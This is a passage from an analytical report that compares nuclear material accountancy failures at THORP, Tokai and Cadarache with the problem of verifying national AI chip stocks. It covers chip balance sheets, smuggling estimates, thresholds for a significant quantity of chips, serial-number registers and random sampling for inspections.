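THORP was supposed to have near-real-time accountancy. Foulkes explains in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy* that BNFL adopted it because so much plutonium was in process at any time. BNFL also expected it to give inspectors short-term assurance against diversion. In 2001, staff from BNFL and Euratom told an IAEA conference that the system was "fully operational". After the leak, the board of inquiry stated that the accounts were not designed to track material in close to real time, and recommended a new tracking system that would. Lyman concludes that the 2001 claim was a bluff.

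There may be a less damning explanation. According to Burrows and colleagues, the accounts for the rest of the plant were based on the measurement in the accountancy tanks. If the frequent balances started from that measurement, they could have worked as intended and shown nothing unusual, because the solution leaked out before anyone measured it. In that case the claim was true of the chemical process but misleading about the plant as a whole.

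Euratom's inspectors don't seem to have noticed the leak before the operator did, even though they had access to the operator's accounts and ran their own statistical tests on process data.

### The other Sellafield figure

Two months before the leak was discovered, an annual report on Britain's civil nuclear sites showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield. Kuperman and colleagues assign this to the site's MOX plant, while some news coverage linked it to reprocessing. The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK* and Lyman's earlier paper both give it as a figure for the Sellafield site, which included two reprocessing plants as well as the MOX plant. Treating it as a site figure is safest, and none of these accounts breaks it down by plant.

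The 29.6 kg figure is also unrelated to the leak, because it covers the financial year 2003/04, which ended before the leak's probable start in July 2004.

The discrepancy's share of throughput is uncertain. Ball (2005), in *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant*, quotes an estimate by the nuclear weapons expert Frank Barnaby that Sellafield reprocessed around 30 tonnes of plutonium a year, which would make the discrepancy 0.1 percent. Thirty tonnes looks too high, because the two reprocessing plants could together handle at most 2,700 tonnes of fuel a year, containing 27 tonnes of plutonium if the usual 1 percent applies to both.

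THORP had averaged only about 520 tonnes of fuel a year, containing roughly 5 tonnes of plutonium. The 29.6 kg unaccounted for would be about 0.6 percent of THORP's throughput alone, and a smaller share if the other plants were included. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said the figure was within international standards of measurement accuracy, which is consistent with either percentage.

### Bias in the streams that nobody measured well

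Ordinary random error cannot explain the original 206 kg gap at the Tokai reprocessing plant. If the 7,100 kg passed through evenly over 26 years and each year's balance had an independent error of 1 percent, the errors would mostly cancel, and the standard error of the total would be only 14 kg. The gap is nearly 15 times that. If the 1 percent error were instead the same every year, the standard error would be 71 kg, which is enough to explain the remaining 59 kg but not the original gap.

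Most of the explained discrepancy came from waste, and hold-up was the largest identified cause at both MOX plants. Underestimating either pushes the balance towards an apparent loss, and this bias can grow as the plant processes more plutonium.

Such a bias undermines the alarm test, which assumes that MUF varies around zero when nothing is missing. The 106 kg of plutonium in Tokai's liquid waste averages about 4 kg a year over 26 years. The plant processed an average of less than 40 tonnes of fuel a year, compared with the 100 tonnes used in the earlier comparison, so an error of 1 percent would give a sigma of 2.7 kg. If a plant of this size left 4 kg of plutonium in waste out of its records every year, an alarm threshold meant to give false alarms in 5 percent of years would give them in 44 percent.

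The evaluator could subtract an expected 4 kg from every balance to stop the false alarms. But if the waste contained only 2 kg, the correction would hide a theft of the other 2 kg every year. Retired and failed AI chips could create the same problem if verifiers had to estimate their number.

Better instruments have improved measurements of waste less than measurements of clean material. Los Alamos and other laboratories developed improved neutron counters for plutonium in waste drums, but Kuperman and colleagues report that the counters don't perform well when the waste is contaminated, uneven and low in plutonium, as it typically is.

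THORP is the exception among the four cases because the plutonium had really left the process, and nobody had misjudged a waste stream. The accountancy tank measurements correctly showed that material was missing, but people misinterpreted them.

### How long an explanation took

The time it took to explain each discrepancy depends on where one starts counting. These are approximate periods for the main ones:

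| Discrepancy | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, liquid waste | Agreement to take samples, 1996 | Revised figures, 2003 | 7 years |
| Tokai, MOX plant | Public disclosure, 1994 | MUF below 10 kg, 1996 | more than 2 years |
| Cadarache, first discrepancy | Euratom's finding, 2002 | Explanation accepted, 2004 | about 2 years |
| Cadarache, hold-up | Plant closure, 2004 | Clean-up results, 2009 | 5 years |
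| THORP, leak | Probable start, July 2004 | Camera inspection, April 2005 | 9 months |

The IAEA's timeliness goal is one month for separated plutonium, the kind a MOX plant handles. Kuperman and colleagues apply the same goal to THORP, but the plutonium that leaked there was still mixed with radioactive waste products, and the IAEA allows three months for such material. The leak lasted about three times that long.

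Investigators could not settle most of these cases by calculation alone. They had to sample old waste, take gloveboxes apart or lower a camera into a room too radioactive to enter. This work needed the operator's cooperation and could interrupt production. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the shutdown after the leak at THORP reportedly cost the plant's owner £1 million a day in lost revenue, and the plant did not get permission to restart until January 2007.

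These costs give operators a reason to hope that a discrepancy is a paperwork error, and their experience usually supports that hope, since most anomalies at an honest plant have a harmless cause. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) describes how everyone at THORP, from operators to managers, believed that a loss of this size had to be a paperwork error, partly because the plant was new and well built. Yet THORP had already had a leak in 1998 that went unnoticed for years. The internal investigation made 28 recommendations, mostly about the drains and their gauges, but nobody kept a formal record of which ones the plant had carried out.

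Slow paperwork makes discrepancies harder to investigate. *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006), a review by the engineer John Large for Greenpeace International, which opposes reprocessing, found that the plant often completed its safeguards audit of a batch months after processing it. By then, an investigator can no longer remeasure the original solution.

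A state that doesn't fully cooperate can delay an explanation even when the amount is trivial. In 2011, IAEA inspectors at a laboratory in Iran measured an amount of natural uranium material that differed by 19.8 kg from what the operator had declared. That much natural uranium contains about 0.14 kg of uranium-235, a tiny fraction of the 75 kg in a significant quantity. The IAEA reduced the discrepancy after analysis and clarifications from Iran, but had not fully resolved it by early 2013.

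### No evidence of theft, but what would prove it?

The authorities reported no evidence that anyone had taken plutonium in any of the four main cases. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted material from the Tokai reprocessing plant, and Japan's science ministry ruled out a removal. According to Hansard (2004), the record of the British parliament, the European Commission found no evidence of diversion in the evaluation of MUF in its report for 2002. In the same report, the Commission called the MUF at Cadarache unacceptable. The two findings are compatible, because a discrepancy can be too large for satisfactory accounting without being evidence of theft.

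Critics reply that the accounts could not have ruled out theft. Ball quotes Barnaby's argument that Sellafield's managers could not prove that the 29.6 kg had not left the site. A spokesman for the site answered that accountancy was only a small part of its security and that getting nuclear material out was "virtually impossible", which Barnaby didn't believe.

Barnaby is right about the accounts, but some of these cases also had physical evidence. THORP's staff found the leaked solution and pumped it back into tanks, so there is little doubt about where most of it went. At Tokai's MOX plant, the clean-out reduced the unexplained amount from 69 kg to less than 10 kg. Physical evidence like this is much stronger than a statement that the original figure was within normal limits.

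The remaining 59 kg at the Tokai reprocessing plant is harder to assess. An error in the reactor calculations is more likely than a theft that nobody noticed over 26 years, especially as inspectors had been present since 1977. But that judgment depends on the cameras, seals and inspections at the plant, and on how unlikely a theft seemed beforehand. The material balance would be the same if the reactor calculations were correct and someone had taken the 59 kg before it reached the product store.

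## A balance sheet for AI chips

Verifiers could draw up a balance for a country's AI chips much as an operator does for plutonium. The result is the *chip-stock difference*, the number of chips that should exist according to production and trade data minus the number that the country declares or inspectors count:

chip-stock difference = S + P + I − E − R − D

- S is the stock at the start of the period.
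- P is domestic production.
- I and E are imports and exports.
- R is the number of chips that failed or that their owners retired.
- D is the number declared or counted at the end.

A hypothetical country starts the year with 100,000 chips, makes none, imports 60,000, exports 10,000 and scraps 5,000. It should end the year with 145,000. If it declares 138,000, the chip-stock difference is 7,000. The missing chips might be in a secret data centre, or perhaps 4,000 are still in boxes and failures exceeded the estimate by 3,000.

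The balance needs a boundary, and location is the most practical one because an inspector can check it. A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to a company in Singapore and be used by a customer in China, so counting by location, by owner and by user would each put it in a different country's stock.

The balance sheet also needs a unit. Inspectors count chips, but a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert them to *H100-equivalents*. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method.

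A tally of AI chips can diverge within months depending on whether it counts chips or computing power. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled.

### Each term and its nuclear counterpart

| Chip balance | Nuclear balance | Where the match fails |
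|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Opening physical inventory | Nobody has counted it, so it is a sum of earlier estimates |
| Production and imports | Receipts | The factory can count chips exactly, but outsiders have to estimate them |
| Exports | Shipments | Customs forms give dollars and broad product categories, often without chip models |
| Failures and retirements | Waste and radioactive decay | Decay follows a known law, while owners decide when to retire a chip |
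| Chips awaiting installation | Hold-up | Inspectors can open the boxes and count |
| Chips declared or counted | Closing physical inventory | A full count has almost no measurement error, but a declaration can be false |

The last row shows the most important difference. If inspectors have full access, almost all the error in a chip balance comes from the book side, which is the estimate of how many chips should be there.

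A national balance also misses chips that enter the country unrecorded, much as a reprocessing plant's accounts miss fuel that bypasses the input tank. If smugglers bring in 50,000 chips with no import record and the country doesn't declare them, both sides of its balance are 50,000 too low and the difference is zero. The chips would show up as missing only in the balance of the country they left, or in a worldwide balance that starts from factory output.

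### How a countable object becomes a bulk estimate

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it ships, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue the company reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides by an estimated average price. An error in a model's revenue or price carries through to the chip count, just as an error in volume or concentration carries through when plutonium is measured by multiplying the two.

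Estimating the number of chips from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion outside China from its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) through October 2025. That is about 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000.

Analysts can also start from the factory. A chipmaker prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on each silicon wafer, discards the faulty ones, and packages the good ones together with stacks of fast memory. The estimate is then

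chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

where yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and each chip needs two dies. A yield of 70 percent gives 2.1 million chips, and 80 percent gives 2.4 million. The supply of packaging and memory sets further limits on how many chips the manufacturers could have finished.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* uses wafers, packaging and memory to cross-check the sales estimates. The comparison is useful because a wrong sales price doesn't affect the wafer count. But die size, memory and yield differ between chips, and manufacturers use components some time before the finished chips are sold.

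In principle, production should be one of the easiest terms to estimate. According to notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate memory production. Estimates for Chinese production are weaker, since Epoch AI takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts. That matters little for the world total, because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It would matter much more in a balance for China alone.

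### How accurate the estimates are

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for two generations of chips sold outside China. Huang actually spoke of 6 million Blackwell processors, counting the two dies in each package separately, and anyone who missed this would have doubled the number. The last row of this comparison counts a Blackwell as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's other figures:

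| Shipped through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +0.3 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −0.46 million |
| All chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −0.16 million |
| H100-equivalents | 10.65 million | 11.5 million | −0.85 million |

The model underestimated the number of chips by only about 2 percent but their computing power by 7 percent, because its shortfall was in the more powerful generation. Epoch AI lists several possible causes, including its price assumptions and the split of revenue between generations, but does not resolve the difference. That is reasonable for studying trends in AI, but a treaty verifier would have to explain the difference of 850,000 H100-equivalents.

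This is also one of the best-documented parts of the stock. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Amazon's chips. Most of the 90 percent intervals in its sales database span a factor of about two, which implies a standard error of 20 to 25 percent for a typical figure if the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. The percentage error in the world total should be smaller, as long as the errors for different chips are partly independent.

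Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an initial worldwide total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later Epoch AI analysis puts sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which 16 million were operating if chips take three months to go into service. An inspector who counted only running chips would then find 4 million fewer H100-equivalents than the sales figures imply, even if no one had done anything wrong.

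The cutoff date also matters. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 10 percent a month. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so analysts must interpolate to get a figure for the end of December. A declaration dated one month later than the estimate could exceed it by about 10 percent even if both were accurate.

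Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips. It assigns chips to the largest companies and to China, and puts the rest under "Other". The problem with this method is that the total always balances, just as a reprocessing plant's accounts would if the plant recorded all missing material as waste.

Mistakes can go unnoticed in the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it hadn't subtracted them from "Other". The error had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Confidence intervals for prices and revenue don't cover bookkeeping errors, just as sigma doesn't cover a mistyped weight at a nuclear plant.

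### Failures and retirements

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. It estimates that chips typically last three to six years, though it calls the exact figure controversial, and argues that retirements hardly matter because most of the world's computing power is new.

A rough calculation supports this for studying trends but not for verification. If capacity has always grown 3.3-fold a year and every chip leaves service at the same age, the share of all computing power ever sold that has left service is 1/3.3ᵀ, where T is the lifespan in years. A three-year lifespan gives 2.8 percent, or about 560,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents. A six-year lifespan gives less than 0.1 percent, or about 16,000. The choice of lifespan, which nobody has settled, therefore changes the count by over half a million H100-equivalents.

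Slower growth would make the problem much worse. If capacity grew by only 20 percent a year for a long time, 58 percent of everything ever sold would be out of service with a three-year lifespan, and 33 percent with a six-year lifespan.

A typical lifespan also doesn't show how many chips break early. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, each percentage point in the annual failure rate is 200,000 H100-equivalents a year. A state could exploit this uncertainty by declaring working chips as scrap, an entry that would work like the "MUF tuners" at a nuclear plant.

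### When exporter and importer disagree

Comparing an importing country's trade records with the exporting country's is a check similar to the shipper-receiver difference. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

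If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, at about $31,000 per chip (the average implied by a large US smuggling case), it would represent about 100,000 chips. Both the price and the share of AI servers are guesses, so the discrepancy is stronger evidence of hidden trade than of a particular number of chips.

At THORP, the receiver measured less than the sender had stated. In the chip trade records, the receiver recorded more than the exporter did, probably because the exporter was the one with a reason to hide the shipment. US rules forbid sending advanced chips to China without a licence, but selling them inside China is legal.

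False paperwork can create such a gap. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers declared as electric components on their way from one Asian country to another. If customs officers had let them through, the trade statistics would have included their value under the wrong product and left out the AI chips.

An actual count of chips has also revealed a shortfall. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is 37 percent of the imports, far too large to be a counting error. But it doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

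### The smuggling estimates as an unresolved gap

The published smuggling estimates are not strictly chip-stock differences, because nobody has a Chinese declaration to subtract from a book stock. But they do show how large a gap can remain when investigators can't count the chips in person.

*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Its evidence includes 132 listings for restricted chips found on Chinese online marketplaces. Multiplying the listings by the stock that sellers advertised gave about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

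Epoch AI's estimate from April 2026 goes up to the end of 2025. It sets the three results side by side, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

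The median estimate of smuggled computing power, about 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be roughly 3 percent of the world's stock but a third of China's. At the upper end of the range, most of China's stock would have been smuggled in.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first, based on *diversion*, began with the chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, according to indictments and journalists. These added up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then divided that total by the share of smuggling it thinks comes to light, for which its 90 percent interval is 10 to 80 percent. That step alone gives a range of about 350,000 to 2.8 million. Discounts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China lower the median to 530,000.

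On the *resale* side, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median from this method is 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two methods roughly agree, which adds some support, but they are not fully independent. Some of the same cases appear in both. The resale model and ChinaTalk's also both borrow from the CNAS estimate. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the mistake would affect all three results, like a faulty tank calibration that the operator and the inspector share. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two methods, so its final range is narrower than either method's own, and too narrow if the methods share errors.

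Two of the documented cases, Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of servers made by the US company Supermicro, account for about 90 percent of the H100-equivalents on the diversion side. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly place only $510 million of them in China.

Public records of individual shipments add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in all. At the price used above, that would be several hundred chips. It also traced 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and considers its total almost certainly too low, so the small number doesn't refute the larger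 estimates.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling gets discovered. Investigators at Tokai could sample old waste and take gloveboxes apart, but the US government can't search Chinese data centres for H100s. More court cases would narrow the range only if they revealed how many similar schemes went unnoticed.

### What would a significant quantity of chips be?

Whether a gap of 660,000 H100-equivalents is a problem depends on what someone could do with them and the smallest number that would be enough to do it. Chips have no accepted counterpart to the 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

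One source of candidates is the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and require approval and monitoring for training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

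The training limits imply a number of chips once one chooses a training time. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves half of that in practice,

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ per second × training time in seconds)

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take 116 chips. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and about a week to reach 10²². The limit of 16 therefore looks like a sensible safety margin, but it isn't a significant quantity. A hidden cluster of 17 chips would break the rule but couldn't quickly train anything near the frontier.

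Leading developers appear to have used much larger clusters. By one outside estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, or roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents. For the newest models, a rough ceiling is xAI's entire chip stock at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers comparable to its median smuggling estimate of 660,000. A single training run may have used only part of that stock.

| Candidate | H100-equivalents |
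|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster under the draft treaty | 16 |
| Enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days | 116 |
| Estimated GPT-4 cluster | about 8,000 |
| All of xAI's chips at the end of 2025 | about 660,000 |

The largest candidate is about 40,000 times the smallest. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is also partly a convention, but it has a physical basis. Below a certain mass, which depends on the design, a chain reaction won't sustain itself, and waiting longer doesn't help. Chips have no such threshold, since someone with half as many can train the same model in roughly twice the time.

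Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their 10²⁴ limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any such treaty takes effect. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a significant quantity of 10,000 chips would have to fall to 1,250 after three years. A treaty would need a procedure for lowering the significant quantity, and a verification system that could only just detect the original quantity would soon be inadequate.

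H100-equivalents don't fully measure what a chip can do, either. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which a count of 8-bit operations leaves out.

The best candidate depends on the treaty's purpose. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would require inspectors to find hidden clusters of about a hundred chips. If the aim were only to stop a secret project on the scale of GPT-4, finding clusters of about 10,000 chips would be enough. Even that would leave little time for a response, because 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

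### An illustrative balance for 20 million H100-equivalents

Suppose production data put the world's stock at 20 million H100-equivalents, with a standard error of 5 percent, which is probably optimistic given the errors described above. Suppose also that every country declares its chips and that the declarations add up without error.

The standard error is then 1 million. By the 3.29 sigma rule, the smallest gap that a test would reliably detect is 3.3 million H100-equivalents, or a sixth of the world's stock. For smaller gaps, with a 5 percent false alarm probability, the chances are as follows:

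| Hidden H100-equivalents | Chance of detection | Standard error needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 116 | 5.0% | 0.0002% |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | 0.015% |
| 660,000 | 16% | 1.0% |
| 1.6 million | 48% | 2.4% |
| 3.3 million | 95% | 5% |

A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would barely raise the chance of an alarm. The estimate would have to be more than 300 times as accurate to detect it reliably. Rokkasho's balance would have to be about 33 times as accurate to detect 8 kg of plutonium, so on these assumptions the chip estimate needs about ten times as much improvement. Even smuggling at the upper end of Epoch AI's range would go undetected about half the time.

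Smaller countries are easier to check, at least in theory. With the same 5 percent error, the estimate for a country that should have 50,000 H100-equivalents would have a standard error of 2,500, and the test would reliably detect a gap of 8,200. But a 5 percent error would be harder to achieve there, because analysts would have to rely on trade records like Malaysia's, and one mislabelled shipment could make up a noticeable share of the stock.

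### Errors that build up until somebody counts

A reprocessing plant's balance starts from a physical count, but a chip balance without one has to start from the previous year's estimate, including its errors. Like cumulative MUF, the chip balance therefore covers multiple years, going back to when the first chip left the factory.

Suppose the 20 million H100-equivalents grow to 50 million in one year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports the same 2.5-fold annual growth for the computing power sold each quarter. If the same wrong price affects every year's estimate, the standard error grows from 1 million to 2.5 million. If the errors for old and new chips are independent, it grows only to 1.8 million.

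A complete count of the first 20 million H100-equivalents would remove their share of the error. A year later, the standard error would be 5 percent of the 30 million added since the count. That is 1.5 million instead of 2.5 million, and the smallest gap that could be reliably detected would be 4.9 million instead of 8.2 million. After another year of the same growth, the stock would be 125 million and the standard error would be 5.25 million instead of 6.25 million. When most of the stock is less than a year old, a single count quickly becomes less useful unless someone also records the new chips as they leave the factory.

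A count can also make old losses harder to see, because the next balance leaves out any chips that a state hid before the count. Verifiers would have to carry the unexplained difference forward, as the IAEA does with cumulative MUF.

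## Checks suited to millions of countable chips

An estimate with a standard error of 5 percent can't reveal 10,000 hidden chips in a world stock of 20 million. Item accounting, the method inspectors use in a nuclear fuel store, could reveal them, but someone would have to record each chip.

### A register of serial numbers

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an early and detailed account of how such a system could work. Under its hypothetical treaty, every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier. Each state tells an international organisation which chips it has, where they are and what they can do, and keeps the list up to date. Chips powerful enough for data centres are allowed only in declared factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker used the treaty to show that methods from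 nuclear arms control could provide most of the verification it would need, and did not recommend it as policy.

A register could follow each chip through its life like this:

1. The packaging plant enters the serial number when a finished chip passes its final test.
2. The seller reports the buyer and the destination.
3. The buyer confirms that the chip has arrived and says where it is installed.
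4. Both parties report any later sale or move.
5. When the chip fails, the owner reports it and keeps it until an inspector has seen it.

A chip register is the closest counterpart to near-real-time accountancy, because each sale or move updates the books. If 1,000 chips leave a seller and no buyer confirms them within two weeks, the register shows an unfinished transfer with their serial numbers, seller and destination. The shortfall of about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, was calculated by comparing two totals. A register would also have listed which chips were missing and where each one was last reported.

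Frequent reporting can also reveal slow theft of chips. A thief who takes plutonium slowly can keep the loss within measurement error, however often the operator closes the balance. A count of registered chips has almost no measurement error, so removing 200 chips a week for 50 weeks leaves 10,000 missing, just as removing them all at once would.

But the reports are only the owners' claims. An owner who secretly sells 10,000 chips can keep reporting them as installed, and hourly reports are no better than yearly ones at revealing the sale until an inspector checks for the chips. And if a factory leaves 50,000 chips off the register, checking that every registered chip is present won't reveal them.

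### How many chips inspectors have to see

To test whether the registered chips are really there, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If they check n chips out of N, each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The chance that all d missing chips escape is then roughly (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to b, the chance of failure that the inspectors are willing to accept, gives

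n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

- n is the number of chips to check.
- N is the number of registered chips.
- d is the number of missing chips that the inspectors want to be able to detect.
- b is the accepted chance that the sample contains none of them.

With 20 million registered chips, 10,000 of them missing and b at 5 percent, n is about 5,990, or roughly one chip in 3,300. On average the sample will include three of the missing chips, and it has a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

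Baker uses a slightly different formula, which treats the checks as independent draws. Each draw has a d/N chance of picking a missing chip, so the number of draws needed is log(b)/log(1 − d/N). This formula also gives about 5,990 for this example.

An estimate based on production would need extraordinary accuracy to detect the same gaps:

| Missing from a register of 20 million | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection | Standard error an estimate would need |
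|---|---|---|
| 116 | 510,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 59,800 | 0.0015% |
| 10,000 | 5,990 | 0.015% |
| 100,000 | 599 | 0.15% |
| 660,000 | 91 | 1.0% |

The comparison makes sampling look better than it is in one respect. A production estimate covers all existing chips, including any that a state has kept secret, while a sample can only show that a registered chip is missing.

The sample needed to detect a given number of missing chips grows in proportion to the register, so a stock of 50 million would need about 15,000 checks. Inspectors also don't need a bigger total sample to judge each country separately, because checking one chip in 3,300 everywhere gives them about a 95 percent chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips in any one country. A country with a million chips would need about 300 checks.

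These figures treat all chips as equally powerful. A new chip that does the work of 2.5 H100s is a better target for diversion, because 4,000 of them amount to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Detecting 4,000 missing chips out of 20 million takes about 15,000 checks if every chip is equally likely to be chosen. Inspectors could need fewer checks if they chose powerful chips more often.

The workload looks manageable by nuclear standards. Baker estimates that each year IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items when they check plants' physical inventories, and verify 25,000 seals. In Baker's extreme case of 2.5 billion AI chips, a 90 percent chance of detecting a serious violation would require 58,000 checks a year if the violation involved 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it involved 10,000.

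Detecting a loss quickly takes more checks, though. If inspectors spread 5,990 checks evenly over a year, they make about 115 a week. They would have only a 6 percent chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips within a week, and would take four months on average to detect it. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting it within a month, they would need about 72,000 checks a year. Even that could be too slow to prevent a violation, since 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in little more than a day.

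### Random choice, access and identity

The formula works only if the missing chips are as likely to be chosen as any others. Suppose the 20 million chips are in 1,000 data centres of equal size, and inspectors save on travel by visiting 100 of them and checking 60 chips at each. If all 10,000 missing chips came from one data centre, half of its chips would be gone and a visit would almost certainly reveal the loss, but the inspectors would have only a 10 percent chance of going there. If they instead spread the same 6,000 checks across all 1,000 sites, with six at each, they would have a 98 percent chance of detecting the loss. A thousand visits a year seems plausible, since Baker puts the IAEA's field inspections at about 2,900.

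Inspectors also have to visit at short notice, or an owner could borrow chips to replace missing ones. An owner could also claim that whichever chip the inspectors ask for was shipped the day before. To prevent this, Baker proposes requiring data centres and stores to keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on.

Secrecy makes access harder to secure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for sensitive purposes, and describes the trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. If a country with 5 percent of the world's chips, a million in this example, refused to let anyone see them, inspectors could not detect a gap there by sampling.

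Baker is more optimistic because states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Checking that a chip is present also reveals less than checking what it computes. But Baker also points out that governments agreed to nuclear inspections after seeing what nuclear weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative in 2023.

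The checks would probably cause little disruption. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 5,990 checks would reduce the world's AI computing time for the year by about 0.008 percent.

The inspectors also have to confirm that the chip in front of them is the one in the register. A number printed on the case proves little, because someone could have moved the case to a cheaper chip, much as a thief might leave a dummy fuel assembly in a pond. A better method is to build a secret cryptographic key into each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and only a chip with the right key can return the correct signature.

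The method fails if somebody can extract the key and put it in another device. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). An inspection that relied on the key alone would have the same weakness, so Baker includes inspections in which experts examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

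Inspectors can make up for an imperfect test by checking more chips, unless substitutes always pass it. If the test exposes half of the substitutes inspected, inspectors need about 12,000 checks instead of 5,990.

### Mistakes in an honest register

Some register entries would be wrong by accident, for example when someone replaces a broken chip and forgets to report it, or types the wrong rack number. If such errors affected 0.1 percent of the register, 20,000 chips would not be where the register lists them, twice the 10,000-chip gap. A sample of 5,990 would pick up about six of these errors, so nearly every round of checks would find something missing even if nobody had hidden a chip.

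If the inspectors could only count absences, they would have to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.15 percent. With the usual 5 percent false alarm probability and a 95 percent chance of detection, they would need about 54,000 checks, nine times as many as before. They would also need to know the rate of innocent errors, which an owner could benefit from exaggerating, just as a plant operator could benefit from exaggerating sigma.

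But each missing chip has a serial number, so inspectors can ask what happened to it. The owner might produce it from a storeroom, or another company might confirm having bought it. Investigating six chips is a small job compared with cutting open gloveboxes at Tokai. If the owners have evidence of an innocent explanation for each one, the original 5,990 checks are still enough.

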